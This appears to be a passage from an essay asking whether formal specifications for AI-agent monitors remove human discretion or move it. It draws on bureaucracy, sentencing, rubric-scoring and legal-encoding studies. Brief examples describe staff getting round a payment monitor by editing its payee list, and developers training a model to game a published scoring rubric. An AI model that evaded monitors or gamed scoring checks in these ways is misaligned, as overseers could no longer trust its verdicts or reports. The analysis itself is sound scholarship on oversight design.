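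The company then adopts one writer's rule. Every later check of this run gives the same verdict, so an auditor would measure no variance. Ten of the twenty writers would still have decided the other way, but the audit doesn't show their disagreement because the company no longer asks them.

Kamath and colleagues prove that Agent-C keeps a run compliant, but their proof holds for the permissive writers' rule as well as the strict writers', so it does not remove the writers' discretion.

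The equation also shows when a monitor reduces the overall variation. Suppose the twenty writers judge runs by hand, each following their own specification but misapplying it one time in ten. The table compares their judgments with a monitor's, first for the evenly split run and then for a run that only one of the twenty specifications would flag.

| Writers who would flag the run | Method | Within one specification | Between specifications | Total variance | Chance that two verdicts differ |
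|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 20 | By hand | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 10 of 20 | Monitor | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 1 of 20 | By hand | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 24% |
| 1 of 20 | Monitor | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 9.5% |

On the evenly split run, the monitor leaves the total variation unchanged. The slips had obscured the difference between the two camps, so removing them makes the second term larger. On the other run, the monitor removes more than half of the variation. The critics' argument is therefore strongest where competent writers are evenly divided, and only experiments with real writers can show how often that happens.

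### From officials to system designers

The argument is older than language-model agents. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how computers changed two large Dutch agencies.

One agency, which awarded student grants, once gave its officials wide discretion. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and gave girls less than boys on the grounds that girls could sew their own clothes. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for their own education. The agency began using computers in the mid-1960s, and by the early 1980s officials mostly pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal. After a new law in 1986, a person looked at an application only if the student objected.

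The other agency collected traffic fines. Before 1990 a police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor or judge could take the circumstances into account. Under the new system a camera photographed the number plate, and a computer sent out a fixed fine.

Bovens and Zouridis argued that discretion had passed to system designers, legal policy staff and computer experts, who chose definitions, made vague terms precise and decided how to link one process to another. Their choices could be legally wrong. For example, the designers of the student-grant system turned the rules on travel expenses into an algorithm, and an administrative court rejected their interpretation. Someone who decides that an approval lasts one hour is in much the same position as those designers, but has no court to correct the choice.

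They also saw a new danger of arbitrariness in rigid rules. Previously, a driver who could prove that a traffic sign was missing might get a lower fine, but the new law did not allow this. This is the reverse of the irrelevance described earlier, because the verdict does not depend on a fact that should count.

### The Colorado benefits system

In *Technological Due Process* (2008), a study of automated decisions in American government, Citron argued that programmers make policy when they turn rules into code, even if they don't intend to. This happens partly because the rules are complex. Federal law limited unemployed adults without children to three months of food stamps, with six exceptions that referred to further exceptions. A programmer might be tempted to code the three-month limit and leave out the exceptions.

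Her main example is the Colorado Benefits Management System, which determined who received food stamps, Medicaid (public health insurance for low-income people) and other support. State programmers wrote the rules into "decision tables", and a contractor, EDS, built the engine that applied them. The tables correspond to a specification and the engine to a monitor. If a table was wrong, even an engine that worked perfectly would have applied it to every case.

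Between September 2004 and April 2007, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the system. One denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that no law authorised. Another gave food stamps to college students who did not work the required twenty hours a week. The error rate for food-stamp decisions was about 2.9% before the launch and 7.4% in 2005, when the national rate was 5.5%. Newspapers reported the cancer rule, but the state took about two years to correct it.

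The system also required caseworkers to enter whether an applicant was a "beggar". Neither federal nor state policy called for the question, so somebody had in effect added a proposition of their own. Citron imagines a 60-year-old woman who loses her apartment, spends two weeks with her sister and then lives on the street. Federal law counts her as homeless, which could entitle her to more food stamps, but the system doesn't count her as homeless. She can't tell whether the caseworker misunderstood her stay with her sister, the programmers wrongly excluded people who stay with relatives, or the "beggar" answer counted against her.

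The Colorado example is stronger evidence that rule writers have power than that they have discretion. According to *The Automated Administrative State* (2020), programmers of benefits systems embedded erroneous rules more often by mistake or inattention than deliberately. A rule that denies cancer patients cover they are legally entitled to is an error, not a defensible choice. A careless writer adds to the second term of the equation just as a thoughtful dissenter does. Tests against cases with known answers can expose the careless writer's error, but they cannot settle whether an approval should last an hour, because that question has no known answer.

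### Whether discretion merely moves

Some critics say that automation changes only who decides. Pasquale (2019), in *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines*, considers a red-light camera whose fines come straight out of the driver's bank account, with no appeal. No individual official's bias would affect the fine, but Pasquale objects that this approach "merely shifts personal responsibility" to the people who write the code. Crafa (2022), in *From Legal Contracts to Legal Calculi*, similarly argues that developers who write contracts as software can embed their own interpretation of the law, so translation into code moves the problem without solving it.

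The argument is right that discretion remains. But saying that discretion "merely" moves implies that its amount and quality stay the same, which the argument does not show. Under a formal specification, the verdict on the run that only one writer in twenty would flag depends less on who judges it or when.

The Dutch evidence also does not suggest that a fixed amount of discretion moves from one group to another. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) concluded in *Automated Discretion* that developers' discretion appeared to have grown since 2000. At the traffic-fines agency, a small team of developers now proposes its own changes to the software, although managers still have to approve them. In complicated areas of law, officials kept some discretion because they could still influence a decision through the information they entered. Zouridis and colleagues also cite Jorna and Wagenaar, who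 found that computers concealed the discretion of front-line staff instead of shifting it.

Similarly, a manager who tires of the agent's questions might click "approve all" every morning. The formula for the approval rule would stay the same and the monitor would report no violations, but the manager would no longer be checking the deletions.

The discretion also changes in kind. A designer who never meets the applicants cannot cut one student's grant because of a car outside the office. Bovens and Zouridis conceded that hardly any room remained for arbitrary power in applying the rules, and Zouridis and colleagues later accepted that individual officials' prejudices no longer affect who receives benefits. Citron adds that distortions in code are likely to help some people and harm others, whereas a prejudiced official consistently harms the same group. But a designer's mistake affects every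 case that meets its conditions, and the designer may never hear from the people harmed or helped by it.

Whether anyone can review the choices also matters. In the abstract of a talk, Citron called programmers' discretion vast and effectively unreviewable. That was a fair description of Colorado, where the state had not published the code and the system kept no record of the facts and rules behind each decision. The choices behind a trajectory specification can be open to review, but if the company keeps the rule, the labelling function or the log secret, an outsider is no better placed than the woman in Citron's example.

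None of these critics concludes that officials should go back to deciding every case by hand. Citron prefers automation where consistency matters more than judgment of the individual case, and opposes it where people must be able to explain circumstances that software cannot anticipate. Bovens and Zouridis propose that agencies publish their decision trees and let citizens ask for an exception when the result is plainly unjust.

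A writer can also leave a decision open on purpose. One of Crafa's contracts lets a customer try out a digital product but forbids publishing the results of the trial. Software cannot reliably detect this, so the contract names an authority that can end the trial and compensate the injured party. The approval rule could similarly require the agent to ask a named person whenever an approval is more than an hour old or does not name the folder. The writer would still have chosen the one-hour limit, but the named person would decide about `invoices-2019` and could look at the folder first.

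## The case that moved discretion can be better discretion

An intermediate position accepts the critics' point that discretion remains, but holds that one visible choice made before anyone knows the case can be better than thousands of choices made one at a time. Whoever chose the one-hour limit exercised discretion over every folder the agent will ever delete, without knowing which folders those would be, while the named person who looks at `invoices-2019` exercises it over that folder alone.

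A manager who sets the limit in January cannot aim it at the colleague whose deletion comes up in March, just as the Dutch designers could not target applicants they never met. The protection is partial, because the manager may know that a one-hour limit will mostly catch a team whose supervisor works in another time zone.

A single choice is also easier to examine. If the agent deletes 10,000 folders a year, the company would have to read a large sample of its reviewers' verdicts to learn how they treat old approvals, but it can discuss a one-hour limit in one meeting.

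Case-by-case decisions can be open to challenge too. Judges publish reasons, and higher courts can overrule them. But this process takes lawyers, hearings and months, and no company will go through it every time an agent deletes a folder. In practice, the alternative to a published rule is usually a reviewer, human or model, whose individual verdicts nobody looks at again.

### What the argument requires

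A formal notation does not bring these advantages with it. Colorado's decision tables were as explicit as any specification, but the programmers had no authority to change benefits policy, and applicants could not read the code. The argument works only if several things are true of the way an organisation makes and uses the rule:

- Someone with authority over the question makes the choice. A programmer who needs a time limit that the policy doesn't give should ask the people responsible for the policy.
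- They make it before the cases arise, and the same version applies to every case until they announce a new one.
- People outside the team can read the rule, the labelling function and the reasons for the choices that others might dispute.
- Anyone whom a verdict harms can put the facts to a person with the power to set it aside.
- If the rule caused the error, its owners change the rule and look again at earlier verdicts that it produced.

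Software can help with the version and the record. The other conditions depend on people, and publishing a specification helps only those who can read its notation correctly. Two systems from 2026 show how much software can do. Both score written text rather than an agent's actions, but they involve the same problem of turning a loose English standard into a fixed one.

### Reading the rubric once

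The model judges that Weng and colleagues tested read the policy afresh for every run. RULERS, a scoring system that Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) present in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, has a language model interpret the marking scheme, or rubric, only once:

1. The model turns the rubric into a "bundle", which contains the qualities to mark, a checklist of 20 items, a description of each score and rules about evidence.
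2. A program stores the bundle with its hash, a short code computed from the contents. Any later change to the bundle would give a different hash, so an auditor can confirm that two essays faced the same one.
3. For each text, a model marks every checklist item as absent, partly present or clearly present, and quotes its evidence. A program checks that the quoted words really occur in the text.
4. A statistical formula, fitted to 200 texts that people have already marked, converts the results into a score on the human scale.

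In the first step, the model can interpret the same rubric differently each time. Hong and colleagues instruct it to act as "a RUBRIC COMPILER, not a rubric author", but when they compiled each of four rubrics three times with GPT-4o, the bundles differed. All three bundles for marking summaries covered coherence, accuracy and coverage. It is hard to prove that a summary is coherent by quoting one sentence, yet the averages that Hong and colleagues report are possible only if one bundle required a single-sentence quotation for all 20 items, while the other two did so for seven and eight.

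Locking therefore removes the variation between essays but keeps whatever bundle the model happened to produce. Unless someone compares the bundles and gives a reason for adopting one, the scores are stable but partly groundless. The hash does not fix this, because it identifies a bundle regardless of the bundle's quality.

Hong and colleagues also tested making the model reinterpret the raw rubric for every text. They measured agreement with human markers on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Locking raised agreement from 0.68 to 0.71 on school essays, from 0.34 to 0.40 on summaries, from 0.51 to 0.53 on essays by learners of English, and from 0.55 to 0.61 on sentences generated from data. Agreement rose in all four cases, but none of the gains is large compared with its statistical error. Because the test measures agreement with human markers, it is only indirect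 evidence about consistency.

Hong and colleagues acknowledge that a vague rubric stays vague after locking. They advise users to record rubric versions and give people a clear way to appeal to a human. RULERS meets the condition about versions but leaves most of the others to its users.

### Turning the rubric into a program

*ExecRubrics* (Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein, 2026) goes further and removes the model from the scoring itself. A language model first translates each criterion, such as "clarity" or "accuracy", into a Python function. These functions then compute the score, so the same text always gets the same result.

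They had three models write such programs for three benchmarks. Each test case has a better and a worse answer, and the program has to score the better one higher. A tie counts as a failure. For comparison, GPT-5.5 also chose between the answers directly, without a rubric.

| Source of the verdict | HealthBench (medical answers) | ArgQuality (arguments) | HelpSteer (general answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
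| Program by GPT-5.5 | 53% | 81% | 64% |
| Program by Gemini 3.5 Flash | 48% | 82% | 75% |
| Program by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 76% | 65% |
| GPT-5.5 judging directly | 64% | 90% | 79% |

The three programs for medical answers came from the same five criteria, but their accuracy ranged from 40% to 53%. The worst failed to prefer the better answer in three cases out of five, and it would repeat the same errors on every rerun. Access to language-processing tools helped in some cases and hurt in others. The best tool-using program for arguments reached 91%, slightly above the direct judge, but no program, with or without tools, exceeded 53% on medical answers.

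These results support the intermediate position in one respect. Because the translation happens before anyone uses the program, an evaluator can test several translations against cases with known answers and reject the bad ones. The choices are also visible. GPT-5.5's program for arguments lists words that count as signs of categories such as evidence, emotion and insult. The insult list includes "trash" and "corrupt", so the program counts an insult in an essay that mentions household trash or a corrupt official. Anyone who reads the list can object to a word, and a programmer can delete it. Similarly, Dhole and colleagues noticed that one of Claude's functions declares a maximum score of 20 although its parts add up to 19.

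Dhole and colleagues warn that "poorly written rules may encode bias" and miss valid answers that use different words. A writer who supports a claim with personal experience may lose points for not using words such as "study", "data" or "according to". If the list of words is published, a developer can also train a model to put "according to" in every paragraph. The owners of a published rule will have to revise it more often as high scores become more valuable.

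### Sentencing guidelines and the hydraulic thesis

Neither system has been in use long enough to show where discretion moves after someone sets a rule, but criminal sentencing has a much longer record. In the early 1970s, the American judge Marvin Frankel complained that judges could give almost any sentence within very wide limits and did not have to explain it. He was objecting both to disagreement among judges and to the lack of grounds for their sentences.

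Many American states responded with sentencing guidelines. Minnesota's, which took effect in 1980, were among the strictest. They used the severity of the offence a person was convicted of and the person's criminal record to determine who went to prison and to set a narrow range for each sentence. They barred judges from relying on anything else in these decisions.

However, prosecutors decide which offence to charge, and can drop or reduce charges in return for a guilty plea. Critics predicted that discretion would simply pass from judges to prosecutors, a "hydraulic" thesis that McCoy set out in 1984. Vance and Oleson (2014), in *Displaced Discretion*, quote the image behind it, a hydraulic brake whose fluid bulges out somewhere else when you press on one part. They also point out that studies of convictions alone cannot detect the shift, because prosecutors act before conviction.

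Miethe (1987), in *Charging and Plea Bargaining Practices under Determinate Sentencing*, tested the thesis in Minnesota. It had a good chance of being right there because the guidelines tightly restricted judges but did not apply to prosecutors. The data covered people convicted of felonies in eight counties: 1,273 from 1978, 1,369 from the first 18 months under the guidelines, and 1,738 from the following year. If the thesis was right, plea bargains should have become more common, and an offender's race, sex, marital status and employment should have had more influence on them.

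| | 1978 | First 18 months | Following year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average severity of the most serious initial charge (1 to 10) | 3.84 | 4.05 | 3.97 |
| A charge dismissed in a bargain | 33% | 32% | 39% |
| A charge reduced in a bargain | 13% | 9% | 8% |
| A bargain about the sentence | 56% | 41% | 47% |
| Any bargain | 76% | 65% | 75% |

Bargaining did not increase overall under the guidelines, and prosecutors did not concentrate charge reductions on the offenders who stood to gain most from them, those one point away from avoiding a presumptive prison sentence. In 1978, these offenders were 8 percentage points more likely than comparable ones to get a reduction. Under the guidelines, they were only about 2 percentage points more likely, or less.

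Social characteristics mattered little more than before, with exceptions in both directions. Unemployed offenders became 11 points less likely than employed ones to get a sentence bargain, whereas in 1978 there had been no clear difference. But offenders who were male, non-white, single and unemployed had faced an extra disadvantage of about 17 points in such bargains, which disappeared.

The county made a much larger difference. With other recorded factors held constant, offenders in Ramsey County, which includes St Paul, were 14 points more likely in 1978 to have a charge dismissed than offenders in the six counties outside the two big cities. By the last period the gap was 37 points. Over the same time, Ramsey offenders went from 14 points more likely to get a bargain about the sentence to 54 points less likely. Miethe was mainly testing for social bias and did not count this as support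 for the hydraulic thesis. But a person's prospects should not depend on the county without a reason, so this looks like a new form of disagreement between prosecutors' offices.

Miethe suggested several reasons why prosecutors did not use their position more. They worked every day with the same judges and defence lawyers and shared their sense of what punishment a crime deserved. Many offices had plea bargaining policies, though most were unwritten. Some prosecutors may also have expected guidelines of their own. Miethe cautioned that such statistical models can miss subtle adaptations. The samples also include only convicted people, so they cannot show which suspects prosecutors chose not to charge.

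### Evidence from other courts

Vance (2009), in *Displaced Discretion?*, ran a similar test in the District of Columbia, which adopted guidelines in June 2004. Vance drew a random sample of 443 felony sentences from 2003 and 438 from 2005, and looked up the original charges in each case by hand. Of these, 266 from 2003 and 263 from 2005 were for non-drug offences. Among people who had pleaded guilty, Vance compared how often prosecutors reduced the charge, how many charges they dropped, and how much the bargain shortened the predicted sentence.

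The guidelines had no statistically significant overall effect on any measure of charge bargaining. For non-drug offences, bargaining shortened the predicted sentence by 1.2% before the guidelines and 2.3% after them. For drug offences, the reduction fell from 1.3% to 0.1%. Prosecutors appeared to file heavier charges and then bargain them down, which Vance reads as a way to reach guilty pleas faster.

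The evidence against the hydraulic thesis is weaker in the District than in Minnesota. The District's guidelines were voluntary, so judges kept much of their discretion and less of it could move elsewhere. The samples were also so small that a moderate change could have gone undetected.

Elsewhere, researchers did find displacement. Vance describes a study of Ohio in which charge reductions became more common after voluntary guidelines took effect, although the changes did not consistently harm disadvantaged defendants. Vance and Oleson report that plea bargains in Indiana rose from 62.4% to 78.4% of cases when the state moved to fixed sentences. A growing caseload can also lead prosecutors to bargain more, so such a rise does not prove displacement.

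The critics' best example is the federal sentencing guidelines of 1987. According to Stith's *The Arc of the Pendulum* (2008), they transferred power to federal prosecutors, who could threaten defendants with a severe guideline sentence unless they pleaded guilty. The drafters had foreseen this danger and tried unsuccessfully to make the rules, rather than the prosecutor's choice of charge, determine the sentence. The guidelines bound judges until 2005, when the Supreme Court made them advisory.

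The same guidelines did make judges' sentences more alike. *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith, 1999) compared the average sentences of federal judges. Cases were assigned at random, so differences in the averages should reflect the judges and not the crimes. Two typical judges differed by about 17%, or 4.9 months, before the guidelines and by about 11%, or 3.9 months, under them. The drop looks larger in percentages than in months because average sentences grew longer.

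Stith nevertheless wrote in 2008 that the federal effort to remove disparity between judges was probably unsuccessful. The two positions can be reconciled, because if prosecutors determine more of each sentence before the judge sees the case, judges' average sentences will move closer together whether or not similar defendants are treated alike.

The evidence contradicts the claim that discretion always passes in full to the next official. How much discretion moves seems to depend on how harsh the rule is, who can influence the facts the rule applies to, and what else restrains those people.

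### What carries over to agents

A judge under Minnesota's guidelines resembles a monitor, since both apply a fixed rule to facts that someone else has already classified. The charge corresponds roughly to the labels the monitor receives. A record of labels and verdicts, like a record of convictions and sentences, cannot show what happened before the classification, so an auditor of agents also needs the raw logs.

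Suppose a bank adopts a rule that its agent may pay only known payees, and a salesperson wants a new client paid quickly. If the salesperson can add the client's account to the list of past counterparties, the monitor will report no violation. The bank could look for this as Miethe looked for changes in charging, by comparing how fast the list grew, and which departments added names, before and after the rule took effect.

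The analogy with prosecutors has limits. A prosecutor sees the defendant before choosing the charge and may want a quick conviction. A fixed text pattern that labels accounts has no such motive and applies the same rule to every run, so it leaves less room for displacement. A language model that labels events during the run is closer to the prosecutor, because it interprets each case. Courts also had restraints that a software company may lack. Nobody represents the customer when a developer edits a list of keywords, whereas the prosecutors in Minnesota faced defence lawyers every day.

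The studies also measure somewhat different harms. Miethe asked whether prosecutors used their discretion against particular social groups, while a company testing agents may care more about whether its staff are lenient with its own product. An organisation should still examine the stage just before the one it has regulated.

### One mistake repeated everywhere

Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, raise an objection that better procedure does not fully answer. They think arbitrary decisions become a moral problem when the same algorithm, or several built from the same data, makes them in many places, because the same person may then lose a wide range of opportunities for no good reason. In their view, arbitrariness alone is usually not a moral problem. If an eccentric human recruiter turns down an applicant, the applicant can try another firm.

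Suppose ten companies use agents to pay the same 1,000 honest suppliers, and each company's monitor wrongly blocks 10% of them. If the companies all use the same rule, they all block the same 100 suppliers, who cannot get paid by any of them. If the companies' errors are independent, about 650 suppliers are blocked by at least one company, but only about 13 are blocked by four or more, and almost certainly none by all ten. About 1,000 supplier relationships are wrongly blocked in both cases, but the shared rule concentrates them on 100 suppliers, who may go out of business.

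The defenders' best reply is that a repeated error is easier to find and correct. If the 100 suppliers all write their account numbers with spaces, their complaints will have the same cause, and one change to the text pattern will help them all. Mistakes by separate reviewers have no common cause to fix. But this reply assumes that somebody collects the complaints and acts on them quickly, which Colorado did not do with its cancer rule.

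Creel and Hellman suggest adding randomness to break up the pattern. Random verdicts would make the monitor unstable again, and nobody could recompute a verdict from the log to check it. A company could instead select blocked payments at random and have a person examine them. The monitor's verdicts would stay reproducible, and someone would eventually review a blocked payment to a supplier with an unusual account number and could see the problem. Companies can also avoid sharing one template, although separate rules will then give different verdicts on the same conduct.

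### Leniency worth keeping

A rule may also work exactly as written and still be too strict. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015), in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, argue that lawmakers wrote many laws assuming that the police would catch few offenders and let some of them off. Automatic detection makes that assumption false without anybody voting to change the law. In an earlier experiment of theirs, a typical driver could have received more than 500 speeding tickets in an hour's drive.

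They propose that whoever automates one stage of enforcement should keep human judgment at a later one. If cameras detect the offence, a person should review the recordings. If a program decides on guilt, a person should review the decision, and if it also issues the penalty, a person should hear appeals. Their example is a driver who speeds to get someone to hospital. Many legal systems would excuse this on grounds of necessity, but a speed sensor has no information about the passenger.

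Company policies contain similar assumptions. A rule that staff must get approval before sending customer data outside the firm may have worked for years because nobody applied it when an employee emailed a customer their own invoice. A monitor that enforces the rule literally will block an agent every time it does the same.

Defenders of explicit rules can answer that the firm should write the exception down. Unwritten leniency often goes to people the official likes or people who know how to ask. Hartzog and colleagues accept that automation can reduce this kind of abuse. Some of their other arguments apply less to software. For instance, they value a citizen's freedom to break an unjust law, but a firm loses nothing comparable when its invoicing agent cannot ignore the policy.

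This answer covers only the exceptions that somebody thought of. No list of exceptions includes every emergency, and a longer list makes the rule harder to check. So there is still a case for human review when the writers did not consider the conduct in question, or when wrongly blocking an action would do serious harm.

However, the reviewer has to examine the case, not just accept the monitor's verdict. Hartzog and colleagues cite Citron's account of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer even when you suspect a fault. A reviewer who has thirty seconds per case and sees the word "violation" in red will probably agree with the monitor. The firm can test this by including some cases that the monitor has wrongly flagged and counting how many the reviewer overturns. It could also hide the monitor's verdict until the reviewer has read the log and reached their own.

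## Whether independent writers turn the same rule into the same specification

If nearly all competent writers would turn the same rule into specifications that give the same verdicts, a writer's discretion matters little, and so does a company's choice of whom to hire. Researchers have tested this mostly with laws, by giving several people the same text to formalise or by running every reading of one text on the same data.

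### Fifty-two programs for one commute

The figure of more than 500 speeding tickets in an hour's drive comes from an experiment in which Hartzog and colleagues had 52 programmers automate speed limit enforcement. According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the programmers were third-year computer science students at the US military academy at West Point. They received speed data from the computer of a commuter's Toyota Prius, along with the speed limits for the route. They had two weeks to write programs that issued mock tickets, and they worked without consulting each other.

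A speed limit looks easier to formalise than most rules, because applying it means comparing two numbers, not deciding what counts as an approval or an irreversible action. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?* reports that everyone had the same numbers for the car's speed and the limit, yet the number of tickets ranged from none to one for every sensor reading above the limit.

One group of programmers had to implement "the letter of the law". Others worked from a detailed specification, which the researchers wrote and a computer scientist and a lawyer checked. The range covers all the programs together, so part of it may reflect the different instructions, and it does not show how much the specification reduced the differences between programs.

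A range also reveals little about the typical program, because two unusual programs out of 52 can set both ends. A bug in a student's code would widen the range just as an unusual reading of the law would. The experiment shows that programmers can differ enormously over a very simple rule, but not how often they do.

Hartzog and colleagues attributed the variation to the programmers' assumptions, according to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013). Some students' programs ticketed every excess, while others tolerated small ones. There is a good argument for some tolerance, since the car exceeded the limit on hilly stretches even with the cruise control set to it. When asked afterwards, all the students said they would not like to drive on roads policed by their own programs, except for one who wanted a back door for herself.

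### One offence or eight

A programmer who allows no tolerance still has to decide how many tickets to issue, because several readings in a row above the limit could count as one offence or several. This is a choice about history, since whether a reading starts a new offence depends on the readings before it.

Suppose the limit is 50 miles per hour and the sensor records these speeds, one per second:

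`51 52 51 50 51 52 53 50 49 49 56 57`

The proposition *over* is true when the reading is above 50. The symbol ● means "at the previous step", so `●over` is true if the previous reading was above 50 and false at the first reading. Each formula in the table is true at the readings that trigger a ticket.

| Policy | Formula | Tickets |
|---|---|---|
| One ticket per reading | `over` | 8 |
| One per unbroken stretch | `over ∧ ¬●over` | 3 |
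| A new offence only after three seconds within the limit | `over ∧ ¬◆[1s,3s] over` | 2 |
| One per trip | `over ∧ ¬●◆over` | 1 |
| Only speeds more than 10 mph over the limit | `over_by_10` | 0 |

A road sign showing 50 is compatible with the first four policies, and many police officers would apply something like the last. One ticket per reading is the hardest to defend, because a sensor that recorded twice as often would produce about twice as many tickets for identical driving. One ticket per trip ignores any further speeding, so a driver who already has a ticket loses nothing by speeding all the way home.

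The same choice arises with agents. Suppose an agent tries to make a forbidden payment, the request times out, and the agent tries twice more. A benchmark could count one violation or three. If it counts three, an agent that retries often will look worse than an equally careless one that gives up.

Under all of the first four policies, the driver broke the limit at least once. A benchmark that only records whether a run contains a violation would therefore show less disagreement than the ticket counts do.

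*When logic lays down the law* (2018) describes how programmers have to fill similar gaps in the regulation of tachographs, the devices that record how long lorry drivers drive and rest. The paper recommends that laws meant for automatic enforcement be as precise as a mathematical text, and discusses making the algorithm itself the official law. Programmers would then all copy the same algorithm instead of writing different ones, but its writer would still have to choose whether to issue one ticket or eight.

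### Three coders and the Copyright Act

West Point's programmers had no legal training. *Encoding legislation* (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, 2023) reports a smaller experiment with three legally trained research assistants who had already worked together on turning Australian legislation into code. The assistants wrote in Turnip, a language with operators for obligations, permissions and prohibitions. A coder first defines propositions, called atoms, and then combines them into if-then rules.

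In the first week, the three coders worked separately on four exceptions in Australia's Copyright Act 1968, which cover research or study, criticism or review, parody or satire, and news reporting. At the start of the second week, they met for two hours and agreed on a list of propositions. They then separately encoded three other sections, which set out what copyright consists of, which works it protects and what infringes it. Each had up to 7.5 hours a week.

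Witt and colleagues wrote a program to compare the coders' files. It calculated the similarity of two files as

`similarity = number of shared items / average number of items in the two files`

They then cleaned the files by hand and compared them again. They put names into a common format, dropped words such as "the", changed verbs to the present tense and repaired some rules that would not run. The table gives the average for the three pairs of coders.

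| | Week 1, no agreed list | Week 2, agreed list |
|---|---|---|
| Propositions, as written | 4.27% | 57.64% |
| Propositions, after cleaning | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Rules, as written | 0% | 1.01% |
| Rules, after cleaning | 16.85% | 38.72% |

The detailed results show that the rise from 4.27% to 57.64% was in the similarity of propositions, although the article's introduction describes it as a rise in the similarity of "encoded rules". The similarity of whole rules rose only to 1.01%, which corresponds to about one shared rule between one pair of coders and none between the other two pairs.

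*From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) also cites these results, but attributes the figures before cleaning to the experiment's first phase and the figures after cleaning to its second. This wrongly suggests that a shared vocabulary alone produced rule similarities of up to 53%, when the original experiment reached that level only with both the shared vocabulary and the cleaning.

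The coders shared more propositions in the second week partly because they had a common list to copy from. Witt and colleagues changed the sections so that familiarity with the text could not explain the increase. But the new sections may have been easier for the coders to encode in the same way, and no group encoded them without an agreed list. With three coders and different sections each week, Witt and colleagues warn against comparing the weeks directly or generalising to other coders.

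### Similar text and similar verdicts

These percentages measure similarity in what the coders wrote, not in the verdicts their rules would give. Witt and colleagues point out that one coder may write "if A or B, then C" as a single rule, while another writes "if A, then C" and "if B, then C". The two versions always have the same consequences, but they have no rule in common when compared as text. So two coders whose programs are only 38.72% similar might still agree about nearly all cases.

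A small difference in style can also matter more than it seems to. One section gives the owner of copyright in a literary, musical or dramatic work an exclusive right over the commercial rental of sound recordings of it, but excludes computer programs. In simplified form, one coder wrote

`work ∧ ¬program → right`

and another wrote a general rule with an exception that overrides it:

`work → right`

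`program → ¬right` (takes priority)

Witt and colleagues consider both versions technically sound and the first arguably more straightforward. However, in the logic behind Turnip, a rule applies only if all its conditions have been established. If the record does not show whether a work is a computer program, the single rule grants no right, because nobody has established `¬program`. In the other version, the general rule applies and the exception does not, so the owner has the right.

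The coders had in effect chosen different defaults for missing information. They might never notice, because both versions give the right to the same people whenever the record is complete. Agents' logs are often incomplete, so a similar difference in a payment rule could determine whether an agent may pay an account whose status the bank has not recorded.

The coders also differed in how finely they divided the text. For the research or study exception, one coder wrote a single proposition, "purpose of research or study". Another wrote eight, which separated, for example, a work produced by someone lecturing in a course of study from one produced by someone teaching in a course of research. Witt and colleagues generally recommend starting with finer propositions, since a further rule can combine them later. A single broad proposition is quicker to write, but it leaves more for whoever labels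 the case to decide.

### One electoral law and several parliaments

An experiment with three or even 52 writers can miss a reading that none of them chooses. Coppola (2026), in *One Vote, Several Parliaments*, instead took three readings of Italy's electoral law that Crafa had identified by analysing the text, and ran each on the votes from the 2022 general election.

The law first divides 245 seats in the Chamber of Deputies among coalitions and parties according to their national vote. It then distributes each one's seats among 27 constituencies. If a party's votes in a constituency entitle it to 2.6 seats, for example, it receives two. Any seats left over go to the parties with the largest fractions, excluding those that have already reached their national total. The text does not specify the order of the constituencies or whether officials must finish one before starting the next.

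A small invented example shows why this matters. Two constituencies have four seats each, and two parties have these entitlements:

| | North | South | National total of seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party P | 2.6 | 2.7 | 5 |
| Party Q | 1.4 | 1.3 | 3 |

Each constituency has one leftover seat, and P has the larger fraction in both. The three readings work as follows:

- **Reading A** finishes one constituency before it starts the next. If North comes first, P gets North's leftover seat, and its two whole seats in South then bring it to five. South's leftover seat therefore goes to Q. If South comes first, Q gets the leftover seat in North instead.
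- **Reading B** gives out the whole seats everywhere and then goes through the constituencies again to assign the leftover seats. P has four whole seats, so it gets the leftover seat in whichever constituency comes first and is then full. The order still matters.
- **Reading C** also gives out the whole seats everywhere first, but it decides at that point which parties are full. P isn't, so it gets both leftover seats and ends up with six. A correction then takes back the one that P won with its smallest fraction, in North, and gives it to Q. The order makes no difference.

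Q has three seats under every reading, but its extra deputy may come from North or South, and so may be a different person.

Parliamentary documents and the official manual indicate that officials use reading C, and Coppola's implementation of it matched the official winners by name in 389 of the 391 seats it covered. With the constituencies in the order of the official worksheets, switching from reading C to reading A replaces four deputies. Reversing that order under reading A replaces six.

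Coppola also ran reading A with 1,000 random orders of the constituencies, which produced 560 different outcomes. Only 74 orders gave the same parliament as reading C. In 292 orders, one or two seats remained empty because no rule in the text could assign them. In another 89, every seat was filled but the parties had different numbers of seats.

The first 200 orders gave 161 outcomes, and all 1,000 gave 560. The count keeps growing with the number of orders tried, so 560 is not the total number of possible outcomes. The figures also don't give the probability that the result would change, because no electoral office would pick an order at random.

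Coppola's test for an admissible reading is also weak: the reading need only perform the operations in the text in an order consistent with the text. A court would also consider the law's purpose, its history and the constitution, and might well accept only reading C, because a reading that leaves seats empty is hard to reconcile with a chamber of fixed size. The difference of eight people between A and C is therefore a better indication of the practical stakes than the 560 outcomes.

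The case supports both sides of the debate about formal rules. Critics can point out that each clause of the law is clear on its own, but the text alone does not determine who sits in parliament; manuals and established practice do. A programmer who had only the text might have chosen reading A, which Coppola calls the most natural, and four different people would have been elected.

Supporters can reply that formalising the text exposed the problem. A lawyer can read each clause without noticing that the order of the constituencies matters, but a programmer has to choose an order to write the loop that visits them. The exercise also pointed to a solution. Parliament could write reading C into the law, since Coppola proves that this reading does not depend on the order unless there are ties.

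The program also worked as an audit, because the two seats it did not match were among four that the Chamber's elections committee had begun investigating in 2025. In one of these cases, the official minutes for Tuscany gave the decisive percentages twice, with different values.

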